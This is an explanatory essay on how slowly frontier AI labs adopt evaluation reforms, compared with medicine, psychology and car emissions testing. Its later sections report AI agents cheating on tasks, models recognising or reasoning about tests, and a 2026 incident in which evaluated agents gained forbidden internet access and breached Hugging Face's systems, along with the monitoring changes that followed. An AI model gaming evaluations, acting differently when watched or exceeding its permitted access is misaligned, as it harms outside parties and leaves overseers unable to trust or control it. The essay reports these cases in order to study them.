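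But a lab's own staff can start testing before a model is finished. Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 4.6 during training, and METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had recommended earlier testing of this kind. Many corrections don't require the new model. Staff can fix an answer key or write the code for error bars between launches, so a short testing window is a poor excuse for leaving a key wrong for a year, though it is a good excuse for a missing experiment.

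### What the corrections cost

Tests have become expensive to run, especially for agents. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). One pass through GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, can cost $2,829 with a frontier model, so five passes to reduce noise would cost about $14,000. Cheaper settings can give misleading results. In another project, the cost of the same tasks varied 33-fold between set-ups, mostly because of the harness.

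Some fresh test material costs far more than the computing. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that clients wanted a harder cybersecurity test built on serious, unpublished flaws. Governments bid up the price of these flaws, and each sells for $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with only 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million.

*Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* estimates that thorough and timely testing of new capabilities might cost millions of dollars a year. A university group or a small non-profit would struggle to pay that, but a frontier lab can afford it. Labs have spent heavily on scores they wanted. For example, Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to do well on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

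Skilled people are harder to get. Glaese said it was hard to overstate the effort behind SWE-bench Verified, and that three reviewers for each problem may have been too few. Olivia Watkins, a researcher on OpenAI's evaluation team, added that a fault is much easier to find by comparing the test with a very capable model's best attempt. Some of the faults OpenAI reported in 2026 would therefore have been hard to find in 2024, when models were less capable, however much it had paid its reviewers.

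### A trial that outlasted four launches

Lack of time is a much better excuse when the correction requires a new study. By early 2025, models were beating experts on written biology tests, but nobody knew whether a beginner could use that knowledge in a laboratory. To find out, the research group Active Site recruited 153 novices and randomly assigned them to work with either AI models or the internet alone. For eight weeks they practised basic procedures, including steps towards rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence.

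The AI group did somewhat better on individual steps, but the groups did not differ significantly in completing all three core tasks. This result surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had made predictions, and several lowered their estimates of the danger.

One of the researchers who ran the trial wrote in an essay published by METR that four people spent more than a year designing and piloting the tasks, getting ethical approval and recruiting the novices. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. According to the essay, labs usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and launching it. The laboratory work alone took eight weeks, or 40 working days, which is twice the European minimum. The results appeared in February 2026 and applied to models from the middle of 2025.

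According to the essay, the trial should have happened earlier, and the first reason for the delay was a shortage of people who can organise such a trial. Commercial interest can't easily explain the delay, since the result was reassuring and a lab would have been glad to have it sooner. Money doesn't explain it either. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for SecureBio's virology test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, and most of the $1.9 million was a fixed cost that would hardly rise if the novices tried another model.

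The essay proposes running trials perhaps twice a year, separately from launches, and using them to check the quicker benchmarks. Each new model would still get the benchmarks, and everyone would better understand the scores. This works only if a lab can tighten its safeguards after a release, which it can't do once people have downloaded the model.

A reassuring trial also has its own elicitation gap. Forty percent of participants never uploaded an image to the AI, though a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped. Novices with more practice or newer models might do better, so a lab could not safely have relaxed its protections because of the result.

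### Secrets

Labs have good reasons to withhold some details of their tests, because those details could help an attacker or leak into training data. But two lessons of evaluation science conflict here, since keeping a test private better protects it from contamination but also makes it harder to correct. Outsiders found the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro because they could read them. Nobody outside Anthropic could have checked its 33 private questions on bioweapons in the same way.

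Commercial secrecy has a similar effect. Watkins told Latent Space that the most advanced AI code belongs to companies, so if OpenAI built a test from its own code, it probably wouldn't release the test. Outside researchers then couldn't judge whether it was any good.

Secrecy can also keep labs from getting information they need. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic said that restrictions on information limited its understanding of who might attempt a chemical or biological attack and what help they would need, so it had trouble judging what its scores meant. Private companies that test models have secrets too. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that some of them refused to run their own questions on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic would keep every prompt for 30 days.

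Confidentiality can restrict the outside reports that might otherwise reveal a problem. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text of its report. METR says the review was meant only to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions. But it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on private information, and it warns readers not to treat the report as formal oversight. METR also tried to avoid inviting comparisons between companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that labs give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side".

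Labs leave gaps even in their reports on ordinary coding and mathematics tests, so secrecy is not the main obstacle to full reporting. Most reports on harmless benchmarks omit token limits, for example, though disclosing them would pose no security risk. Even for sensitive tests, labs could make more use of STREAM's option of showing the details to an independent body.

### Scattered research

Someone who wants to fix a lab's tests has a lot to read, and it is spread across journals and conferences for different kinds of researchers. Angulo and colleagues observe that work on contamination appears mostly at machine-learning and language-technology conferences, that work on elicitation appears mostly in AI safety circles, and that the two rarely cite each other. Even within contamination, the papers on answers that a model finds during a test are entirely separate from those on training data.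 Much of the reading is also recent. More than half of the critical studies that Eriksson and colleagues collected from the decade to 2024 were published in 2023 or later.

One would expect people to fix the fault they know about and overlook a related one, and this has happened. STREAM, several of whose authors work on dangerous capabilities, asks for detailed reporting of elicitation but leaves out contamination.

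Still, this can't explain much of the delay at the largest labs, because they employ specialists in both subjects and sometimes deal with both in one card. OpenAI had itself just written about unfair tests when it recommended SWE-bench Pro after checking only for leaks.

### When the research is doubtful

A lab may also wait because it isn't sure the correction works. Critics tend to underrate this reason. Contamination detectors miss small leaks, and OpenAI's recommended replacement for a broken benchmark turned out to be broken too. Anthropic rightly says in the Opus 4.6 card that "decontamination is not an exact science".

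Waiting to adopt larger token budgets is the best example of a delay that was harmless for a while. Larger budgets seldom helped in AISI's cyber tests until late 2025, so a lab that ignored the earlier advice to use them would have lost little accuracy for a year or two, and then a great deal within a few months. Waiting was reasonable as long as somebody kept checking whether larger budgets had started to help.

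Sometimes nobody knows how to test for a problem that has already become obvious. In 2025, ChatGPT began flattering its users excessively. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler says that OpenAI had not run the right tests for this and definitely should have had some. But when Adler tried some to see what they would have found, Adler called the results "extremely weird".

A lab with this kind of doubt is justified in leaving a score alone but not in staying silent, because it can say that it doesn't know. Angulo and colleagues accept "unknown" as an answer on their disclosure form, and it is often the only honest answer an outsider testing a closed model can give. Error bars and attempt counts don't raise this problem, since nobody seriously disputes how to count attempts.

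### The case that labs are not slow

Much of evaluation science comes from the labs themselves, including one of the first large studies of contamination, the audits of SWE-bench and Miller's advice on error bars. On this view, it is wrong to describe labs as ignoring what researchers discover, because those researchers often work at the labs.

Critics also tend to study the lessons that labs have not adopted, and few people notice the ones that have become routine, so labs look slower than they are. For the Opus 4.6 system card, for example, Anthropic averaged most results over five trials and its SWE-bench results over 25. It ran each of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks 15 times, in three batches at different times, in case conditions on its computers affected the scores.

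Comparisons with rivals have improved too, at least at Anthropic. When it launched Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it used year-old scores for GPT-4, although OpenAI had since released a better version. Chan found that the newer GPT-4 beat Claude on more than half of the benchmarks where both had scores. Two years later, Anthropic was running OpenAI's model itself and publishing the higher of the two results.

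Labs' internal practice may be further ahead than their system cards suggest. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning and told it about model misbehaviour inside the company. METR found this reassuring because it showed that OpenAI's monitoring was catching such incidents. Readers could not have learned from the system card alone how much OpenAI's monitoring could detect.

Lack of space in the cards is a weaker defence for omitting token limits, because any lab could publish them elsewhere and refer readers to them. Anthropic already does this for other details in the Opus 4.6 card, sending readers to an earlier card for its methods of removing leaked questions and to a web page for its Terminal-Bench set-up.

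People inside a lab can also know a lesson for years without the lab acting on it. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, Adler complained that labs were not testing versions specially trained for dangerous tasks. Such tests would show how far an attacker could push a model. Only OpenAI had committed to running them, and Adler found little evidence that it had followed through. A reader named Daniel, who had helped start work on dangerous-capability tests in 2022, replied that he had told colleagues at the time that their tests would be "worse than useless" without this step. They had all agreed and said they would get to it eventually, but almost three years had passed. OpenAI did run tests of this kind before it released gpt-oss-120b, which attackers could retrain themselves.

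## How medicine, psychology and vehicle testing took up measurement reforms

Three years is short next to the 17 years that medical research supposedly takes to reach patients. People often quote that figure when arguing that reform is slow, but the evidence for it is thin. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) found 23 papers that measured such delays, but few of them measured the same thing.

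Three sets of researchers had each come up with 17 years. One followed drugs from discovery to sale, which took 10 to 17 years. Another traced research on newborn care back through four generations of citations, which spanned 13 to 21 years. Balas and Bohen added up delays from separate studies of different stages, including one stage that had taken 6 to 13 years. When Morris and colleagues allowed for that range, the total became 17 to 23 years. No other paper in the review followed research all the way into medical practice.

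An average also hides how much the delays vary. A review of the evidence for clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks took six years to lead to a standard recommendation. Doctors widely gave another drug, lidocaine, as a precaution for 25 years with no evidence that it worked. New statistical methods are probably the closest match to evaluation science. They took four to six years to collect 25 citations in health research, though citations measure attention more than use.

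The figure has nevertheless become more widely accepted since the review came out, according to the 2020 paper *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application*. Histories of particular reforms are a better guide to how labs compare, because the warning, the change in practice and the effect can each be dated.

### Medical journals and the trial registry

A drug company can make a useless drug look effective by running ten trials and publishing only the two that succeeded. A researcher can do the same by measuring twenty outcomes and reporting only the best one. Both are much harder if researchers must publicly register each trial and its main outcome before recruiting patients.

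In 1986, the researcher Simes argued for an international registry of clinical trials. A 1997 US law required registration of some trials for serious or life-threatening conditions, and the government opened the registry ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000. But in September 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) still described registration as "largely voluntary" and said that registries held only a small proportion of trials.

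The committee's 11 journals announced that they would stop considering unregistered trials. In May 2005, *Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005) repeated that researchers had to register a trial before enrolling patients. The rule took effect that July, and trials already under way had until 13 September to register.

Researchers rushed to comply with the journals' requirement. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, counted 13,153 entries on 20 May and 22,714 on 11 October, an increase of 73 percent. Universities, foundations and similar bodies had registered 273 trials of treatments by May and 4,825 by October. Companies also registered many trials that the 1997 law did not cover, which suggests that they were responding to the journals. Their entries for trials outside the US system for investigational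 drugs rose from 77 to 1,348.

By April 2007 the registry held more than 40,000 trials. Laine, Horton and colleagues (2007) recalled in *Clinical trial registration* that researchers and sponsors had feared the rule would be a burden and stifle competition. Three years after the announcement, the editors considered registration normal. The journals acted 19 years after the idea was proposed, and most of the visible change then took about a year.

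The quality of the entries depended on what somebody checked. In May 2005, 120 of Merck's 132 entries for drug and vaccine trials gave neither the drug's name nor its company serial number. By October, only one of 184 lacked both. But the registry let companies leave the main outcome blank, and an entry without one does little to stop a researcher from choosing it later. Pfizer filled in the main outcome for 221 of its 224 new entries, and Novartis for 8 of 239.

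Reporting of trial registration numbers also varied by journal. *Trial Registration Numbers Are Underreported in Biomedical Publications* looked at trials published in November 2010. In the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' own journals, 38 of 39 reports gave a registration number. In other journals that followed the committee's rules, only 95 of 190 did. Some of the trials reported without a number may have been registered, but a journal that doesn't ask for the number can't easily check.

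*Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR* reports that registrations in one Japanese national registry peaked around the September 2005 deadline, then stayed below 40 a month for about two and a half years. A deadline can produce a burst of compliance among people with papers to publish without changing what others do.

Medicine's trial registration reform is still incomplete after two decades. In *Impact of ICMJE Trial Registration Policy at 20 Years*, Nelson, Tse and colleagues examined 434 papers from 2024 and found a registration number in 82.7 percent. They checked 100 of the registered trials more closely and found that 23 were registered late and that 25 of the 135 main outcomes in the papers did not match the registry. Thirteen of those 25 were missing from the registry altogether. Studies from about ten years earlier had found much the same.

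### Fewer successful heart trials

Registration should make false successes rarer. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for this effect in 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US government's heart institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8 percent) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

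The best evidence that registration mattered comes from the other outcomes in the later trials. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure that was not their declared main outcome. If the researchers had been free to make that measure the main outcome afterwards, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48 to 56 percent) would have looked successful, almost the same share as before 2000. The range depends on whether the 12 include the two trials that succeeded on their declared main outcome.

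Kaplan and Irvin also tested rival explanations. Beating another drug is harder than beating a placebo, but the share of trials using a placebo hardly changed. Industry support was very common in the later trials, which should have produced more successes. But ordinary care for heart patients had improved, leaving less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. The study therefore doesn't establish that registration caused the drop, as Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge.

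The dates are another reason for caution. Thirteen of the later trials came out before the journals' rule took effect in 2005, and only one of those found a benefit, so the rule can't have caused most of the fall. Eighteen of the 25 were first funded before 2000, when the registry didn't yet exist. Their researchers registered them before publication, but not necessarily before the trials began.

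What the trials measured had also changed, but this doesn't explain the fall in successes. Ten of the 17 early successes were on outcomes such as weight, blood pressure or narrowed arteries, which are often easier to improve than survival. But among trials whose main outcome was death or an event such as a stroke, successes still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21, by a rough count.

Eight percent is low even for large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 33 of 120 very large trials (about 28 percent) significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome. Registration probably accounts for part of the drop in the heart trials, but a before-and-after comparison of 55 trials can't establish how much.

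### A reporting law without fines

Registration makes a trial's existence public, but not its results. In 2007, Congress therefore required the sponsors of many US trials to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. Officials took another decade to issue the rule that settled which trials the law covered. The rule allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, to fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day for each late trial.

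DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked all 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results for 63.8 percent of them, and on time for only 40.9 percent. The US government did worst, posting results on time for 31.4 percent of its own trials. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected more than $4 billion in fines, but they found no record of any. They thought this lack of enforcement was the likely reason for the poor compliance.

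Companies were more likely than universities to report trial results on time, which is evidence against the view that commercial interest explains most secrecy. Tidmarsh points out in *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity* that large companies usually have departments for reporting. Commercial interest may still have played a part, since a company's trial was more likely than a university's to stay unreported once it had missed the deadline.

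The few warnings the FDA sent seem to have worked. In *Strengthening the FDA's Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements*, Ramachandran, Morten and Ross (2021) obtained 57 letters that the FDA had sent over eight years about missing results. More than 90 percent of the recipients then reported their results, typically in about three weeks. The FDA had chosen whom to warn, so other sponsors might respond differently, and some recipients might have reported anyway. Still, a letter costs very little, and thousands of sponsors had never received one.

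Enforcement has grown slowly since then. In response to a petition, the FDA agreed to publish its preliminary warnings but refused to impose fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. Public Citizen complained in its 2023 *Outrage of the Month* that no sponsor had ever paid a fine. By 2025, the maximum fine had risen to $14,724 per study per day, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*. By spring 2026, the FDA had sent 232 preliminary warnings in 13 years and eight formal notices, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*.

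Nineteen years after Congress passed the law requiring trial results to be reported, the FDA still enforced it mostly through reminders. In March 2026, the agency wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers after its own analysis found no results for 29.6 percent of the studies that the law very probably covered. That October, it sent more formal letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

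Some institutions improved by organising the work better. Stanford's medical school set up a central office and sent department chairs regular compliance reports. In *Improving ClinicalTrials.gov compliance*, Patton, Basaca and Brown (2018) describe a dramatic turnaround in 17 months. They were describing their own programme, but the result is consistent with the advantage that large companies have.

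### Psychology's small samples

Psychologists had a clear warning about their methods much earlier. In 1962, Jacob Cohen reviewed a year of studies from a leading journal and estimated their statistical power, which is the chance that a study detects an effect that exists. The typical study had a roughly even chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

The remedy was mostly to recruit more people. If the true averages of two groups differ by half a standard deviation, an experiment with 30 people in each group has about a 48 percent chance of finding a significant difference at the usual 5 percent threshold. With 64 in each group, the chance is about 80 percent. Researchers can do this calculation in minutes, but recruiting and testing the extra 68 participants takes time and money.

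*Do Studies of Statistical Power Have an Effect on the Power of Studies?* (Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer, 1989) examined a later volume of the successor to the journal Cohen had surveyed and found that statistical power had not improved in more than two decades. Cohen's work was well known by then, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation. Journals went on accepting small studies with significant results, and a researcher who doubled the sample size could run only half as many experiments.

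Small samples should have left psychology journals full of failures. If a share *t* of the hypotheses that researchers test are true, the expected share of positive results is

*t* × power + (1 − *t*) × 0.05

If studies have 50 percent power, no more than half their results can be positive on average, even if every hypothesis is true. Yet Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found in *An Excess of Positive Results* that 96 percent of a sample of ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis. Reaching 96 percent honestly would require almost perfect power and almost no false hypotheses. It is much more likely that many negative results went unpublished, or that researchers tried different analyses until one gave a positive result.

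Reform came to psychology after a run of embarrassing failed replications in the early 2010s. One of the new practices was the registered report, which the journal *Cortex* introduced in 2013. Researchers submit their question, sample size and planned analysis before they collect data, so reviewers can demand a larger sample while the researchers can still recruit one. If the journal accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the paper whatever the result, provided the researchers follow the plan.

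Scheel and colleagues found that only 44 percent of first hypotheses in registered reports were supported. That figure is believable, because studies with 90 percent power would produce it if about 46 percent of the hypotheses were true.

Researchers chose which format to use, which weakens the comparison. Many of the registered reports were replications, and researchers tend to replicate findings they doubt. Some of the gap between 44 and 96 percent therefore comes from testing less likely hypotheses, but the gap is probably too large for that to explain all of it. Registered reports also remain a small part of psychology, so their success doesn't mean that the rest of the field has solved Cohen's problem.

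### Cars that passed in the laboratory

European regulators used to approve a new car's emissions entirely in a laboratory. The car ran on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds while instruments measured its exhaust. Manufacturers knew the sequence in advance and could tune an engine to be clean during the test, even if it was much dirtier in traffic. A developer who trains a model on the pattern of a benchmark does something similar.

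By 2011, the European Commission's own research centre had fitted diesel cars with portable instruments and found that they emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than the limit allowed. Regulators began to develop a road test, but manufacturers kept selling cars that had passed only a laboratory test.

In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions from three diesel cars on American roads for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group. They reported in May 2014 that two of the cars, both Volkswagens, had emitted many times the legal limit. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator tested them again and still found too much pollution.

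Road measurements exposed a discrepancy between the laboratory and road emissions of Volkswagen's diesel cars more than a year before the company admitted the real cause in September 2015. Its software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel to detect laboratory tests, and ran the full emission controls only then. The company confessed after US regulators made clear that they would not approve its next diesel models without a proper explanation.

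The scandal was only partly responsible for the European road test, because governments had already approved the first part of the rules that spring. They agreed binding limits soon after the scandal, and the test became compulsory for new models in 2017. Manufacturers won a concession that at first let a car emit about twice as much nitrogen oxide on the road as in the laboratory. Even so, roadside measurements later found that diesels approved under the road test polluted much less than older ones that had met the same laboratory limit. This before-and-after comparison is more convincing than the one from the heart trials, because the rule required manufacturers to reduce the same emissions that the instruments measured.

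### What moved the slow reforms

The reforms went fastest where somebody could withhold something that researchers or companies wanted.

| Reform | Power to refuse | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Larger samples in psychology, from 1962 | Journals could have refused small studies but rarely did | No improvement after two decades |
| Trial registration, 2005 | Journals refused unregistered trials | 73 percent more entries in under five months |
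| Posting trial results, from 2007 | The FDA could impose fines but did not | 41 percent of trials on time in 2019 |
| Registered reports, 2013 | Journals can refuse a weak plan before the study starts | 44 percent positive results, against 96 in ordinary papers |
| Road tests for cars, 2017 | Regulators can refuse to approve a model | Much lower emissions on the road |

A requirement is easiest to enforce when the researcher or company needs the enforcer's approval. A journal editor sees each paper anyway and can check for a registration number in seconds. The FDA had to search for missing results among thousands of trials and then start a legal process against each sponsor. Posting results is also more work than registering a trial, so some of the difference in compliance would probably have remained even if both rules had been enforced equally.

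Outside measurement had a weaker effect by itself. Cohen precisely measured the low statistical power of psychology studies, and Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer later measured it again, but practice didn't change much after either study. European officials had good data on road emissions years before they introduced a road test. But gatekeepers often depended on outsiders to know what to refuse. American regulators had already approved the Volkswagens when university researchers measured their emissions on the road.

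A rule also lasts longer if following it is part of someone's job. Stanford's central office made this so for reporting trial results. Registered reports go further and remove much of the reason to cheat, because reviewers see the sample size before the experiment and the researcher no longer needs a positive result to get published. A reporting law leaves that reason in place and adds a penalty.

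Public embarrassment also helped bring about the reforms. Zarin and colleagues note that undisclosed safety problems with the drugs Paxil and Vioxx had raised demand for trial registration before the journals' rule took effect. Failed replications in psychology and Volkswagen's emissions scandal added similar pressure in their fields. In all three fields, though, people had already worked out the remedy, and the scandal mainly made it harder to keep postponing it.

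### Where the comparison with AI labs fails

A frontier lab can publish a system card on its own website and release the model the same day, without a journal's approval. If a scientific conference rejected a paper about the model for lacking error bars, the lab would lose little, because customers don't wait for the paper. Some governments have begun to regulate what labs report, but no editor or regulator routinely sends back a system card for omitting token limits.

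Models also change much faster than drugs or cars. The medical editors gave researchers about ten months' notice, and US sponsors have a year to post results. At Anthropic's pace in the summer of 2026, a lab given a year to report could replace a model several times before the report was due. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) warn that developers releasing models rapidly may not have time for long documentation.

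Frequent model launches have one advantage, which is that a lab can fix a test's answer key before its next model. A clinical trial that measured the wrong outcome for five years is very hard to repair. Because labs reuse many of their tests, outside reviewers could also examine a test's sample size, token budget and grader between launches without delaying a release, much as they examine the plan for a registered report.

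Volkswagen's software was a simpler problem than a language model that behaves differently under test. Engineers had written code to recognise the laboratory, and investigators could find it and make the company remove it. A language model may learn to recognise tests without anybody intending it, and the ability isn't stored in separate code that someone can delete. Reading transcripts would not reliably reveal the problem, since a model such as Mythos 5 can reason about being graded without putting it into words.

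A road test for AI would also be hard to design. An instrument in a car's exhaust measures the same gas on a motorway as in a laboratory, and the law sets a limit for that gas. In ordinary use, nobody knows the right answer to most of the questions people ask a model, and the most dangerous requests are rare. Regulators can let a dirty car run for an afternoon to measure its emissions, but they can't wait until a real attacker uses a model to learn whether it helps with a biological weapon.

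There are very few frontier labs, however, so a small group of outsiders could read every system card in the week it came out and publish a list of what was missing. DeVito and colleagues, by contrast, needed software to follow 4,209 trials from a large number of companies, universities and government bodies, many of which rarely ran one.

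## What has made uptake faster: outside testers, incidents, standards and law

Labs face outside pressure even though system cards don't need a journal editor's approval. Independent testers check some of their models, standards bodies publish advice, and governments have begun to pass laws. Sometimes a test goes so badly wrong that everyone involved has to change something. A new requirement is weak evidence that uptake has sped up, because a lab may ignore it or may already have been meeting it. A dated change in a lab's tests or reports is better evidence, especially if the lab says what prompted it.

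### What outside testers can do, and on what terms

METR lists 15 evaluation reports on particular models between March 2023 and September 2026. It produced 12 of them in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover Chinese models that anyone can download, so METR didn't need permission to test them. None of the 15 reports covers a Google model. Coverage is thin compared with the pace of releases, with only one report on an Anthropic model in 2026.

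AISI gets deeper access than most testers. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), it can switch off developers' filters during a test as a trusted partner. It was the only government body outside the United States with access to Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the institute's government backing at £360 million. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was to receive about $10 million in 2026.

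Three more companies, Google, Microsoft and xAI, agreed this year to share early versions of their models with the American centre, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. In June, President Trump signed an order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, though Newsday (2026) notes that developers can decline. A month would be far longer than the few days that many testers have had. But the administration reportedly finished the framework for these reviews in early August and declined to publish it (Center for American Progress, 2026). A coalition of advocates asked for its release in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). While the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell how the centre tests models or whether its findings have changed anything in a system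 card.

Private testers work under contract, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements. OpenAI usually requires the non-disclosure agreement and prior approval that METR accepted for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its definition of confidential information covers whatever a tester discovers by using a version of a model that isn't publicly available. The best tests of dangerous capabilities use versions without safeguards, which OpenAI doesn't normally release, so a tester's most important findings seem to stay confidential until OpenAI agrees to publish them.

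### Findings that reached a lab's own documents

OpenAI says that outside reviewers' recommendations changed the final training process it used when testing gpt-oss for misuse. It published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest. The reviewers read OpenAI's methods and early results while the methods could still be changed, much as reviewers do for a registered report in psychology, and the process took weeks rather than years. They did not repeat the experiments, which few organisations outside the big labs could have run.

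AISI's work on token budgets also reached OpenAI quickly. In March 2026, AISI asked testers to disclose their token limits. On 29 May, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cited AISI's tests on simulated networks, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent. OpenAI concluded that if a score is still rising when the budget runs out, the report should call it a lower bound.

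However, OpenAI gave this advice to outside evaluators before it routinely followed the advice in its own launches. None of its entries in McFadyen and colleagues' list included a token limit.

The playbook also uses a METR result to explain why testers should look for cheating every time. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. After people reviewed the successful attempts and found that some involved cheating, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. OpenAI published both figures, even though quoting only the higher one would have made its model look better.

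### Testing Claude Fable 5 from outside

Testers without special access found Claude Fable 5 much harder to test. Anthropic's filters screened every prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or engineering AI models. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged prompt went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Most testers used the API instead, where a flagged prompt got a refusal unless the tester had arranged for Opus 4.8 to answer. Each tester therefore had to decide whether to count answers from Opus 4.8.

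A model's score can depend heavily on how testers handle refusals. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores. On GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, Fable 5 scored 93.18 percent and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5 scored 55.56 percent and ranked 94th. On the company's overall index, the two scores differed by only 0.22 points, because few of the index's questions set off the filters.

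The higher GPQA score mixes results from two models, and the lower one mostly reflects how often the filters were triggered, so neither measures the underlying model's knowledge. Customers may well want a score that includes refusals, since they get refusals too. But Vals AI got refusals on nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions, so the filters blocked outside testing in the subjects where an independent check on Anthropic's results would be most useful.

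Anthropic's 30-day retention of prompts had also discouraged some testers. This obstacle is avoidable, since OpenAI says it arranges not to retain some outside testers' data at all.

### How much access is enough

Labs, testers and regulators often talk about "access" without defining it. In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues proposed three levels of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

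| Level | What the tester can do with the model | What the lab tells the tester | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with filters off | Brief statements about its own tests and safeguards | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Also see the probabilities behind each word and train the model on the tester's own data | Methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals | A large jump in capability |
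| AL3 | Examine and alter the model's internal workings | Full test reports and transcripts | A step change, or a release that depends on the result |

Each step makes a particular error less likely. Word probabilities let a tester estimate performance more precisely than a handful of sampled answers would. Extra training can bring out an ability that prompts miss, giving a better idea of the worst case. Full transcripts show whether the lab's model failed a test because it couldn't do the task or because the test was set up badly.

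Outside testers usually get access near the bottom of this scale. Even the raw reasoning that OpenAI showed METR for GPT-5.6 Sol counts as the shallowest kind of model access, though it is still valuable, because testers who see only a model's answers can miss reasons to doubt a reassuring result. For example, Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a test in which a high score might have blocked its release. The model answered correctly despite this reason to underperform, but its reasoning showed clear signs of recognising an alignment test in 52 percent of those samples, compared with none in a comparison set.

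Labs reasonably object to giving testers the deepest access, because a tester who can examine a model's internal workings might be able to reconstruct parts of it, and one who works for several labs might carry secrets between them. Charnock and colleagues think labs can reduce these risks by having testers work on the lab's premises or through an interface that doesn't give them the model itself. Supervising them would still take staff time. The proposal also reserves the highest level of access for cases such as a release that depends on the result. Since dangerous-capability evaluations are supposed to inform releases, most of them could easily qualify for that level.

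### The incidents of July 2026

OpenAI had warnings well before its models attacked Hugging Face's systems in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team had noticed agents getting forbidden internet access in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July.

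One cause was a familiar fault in tests. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed in the messages they left for one another. OpenAI had spent two years finding impossible tasks in SWE-bench because such tasks distorted scores. In this evaluation, models that got stuck on unsolved tasks kept trying, and their attempts grew more reckless.

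OpenAI announced its changes within six weeks of stopping the runs. It now monitors the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. It is building more isolated test environments and training models to stop or report the problem when a task is broken. Staff who get a severe alert are expected to pause the work if they can't rule out danger within 30 minutes.

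Most of these changes needed no new science. OpenAI already monitored most of its internal coding agents in this way but had not extended the monitors to these evaluations. It later found that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI names the incident as a reason for the changes, which is good evidence of cause and effect, but it also cites GPT-6 Astra's capabilities as a separate reason.

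OpenAI's explanation of the attack also moved closer to the one given by the investigators from METR and Redwood Research. In its August account, OpenAI added that most of the agents already had the right answer and carried on because they thought the grader would check how they had found it. Both reports came out on the same day, so the dates don't show whether the investigators led OpenAI to change its explanation.

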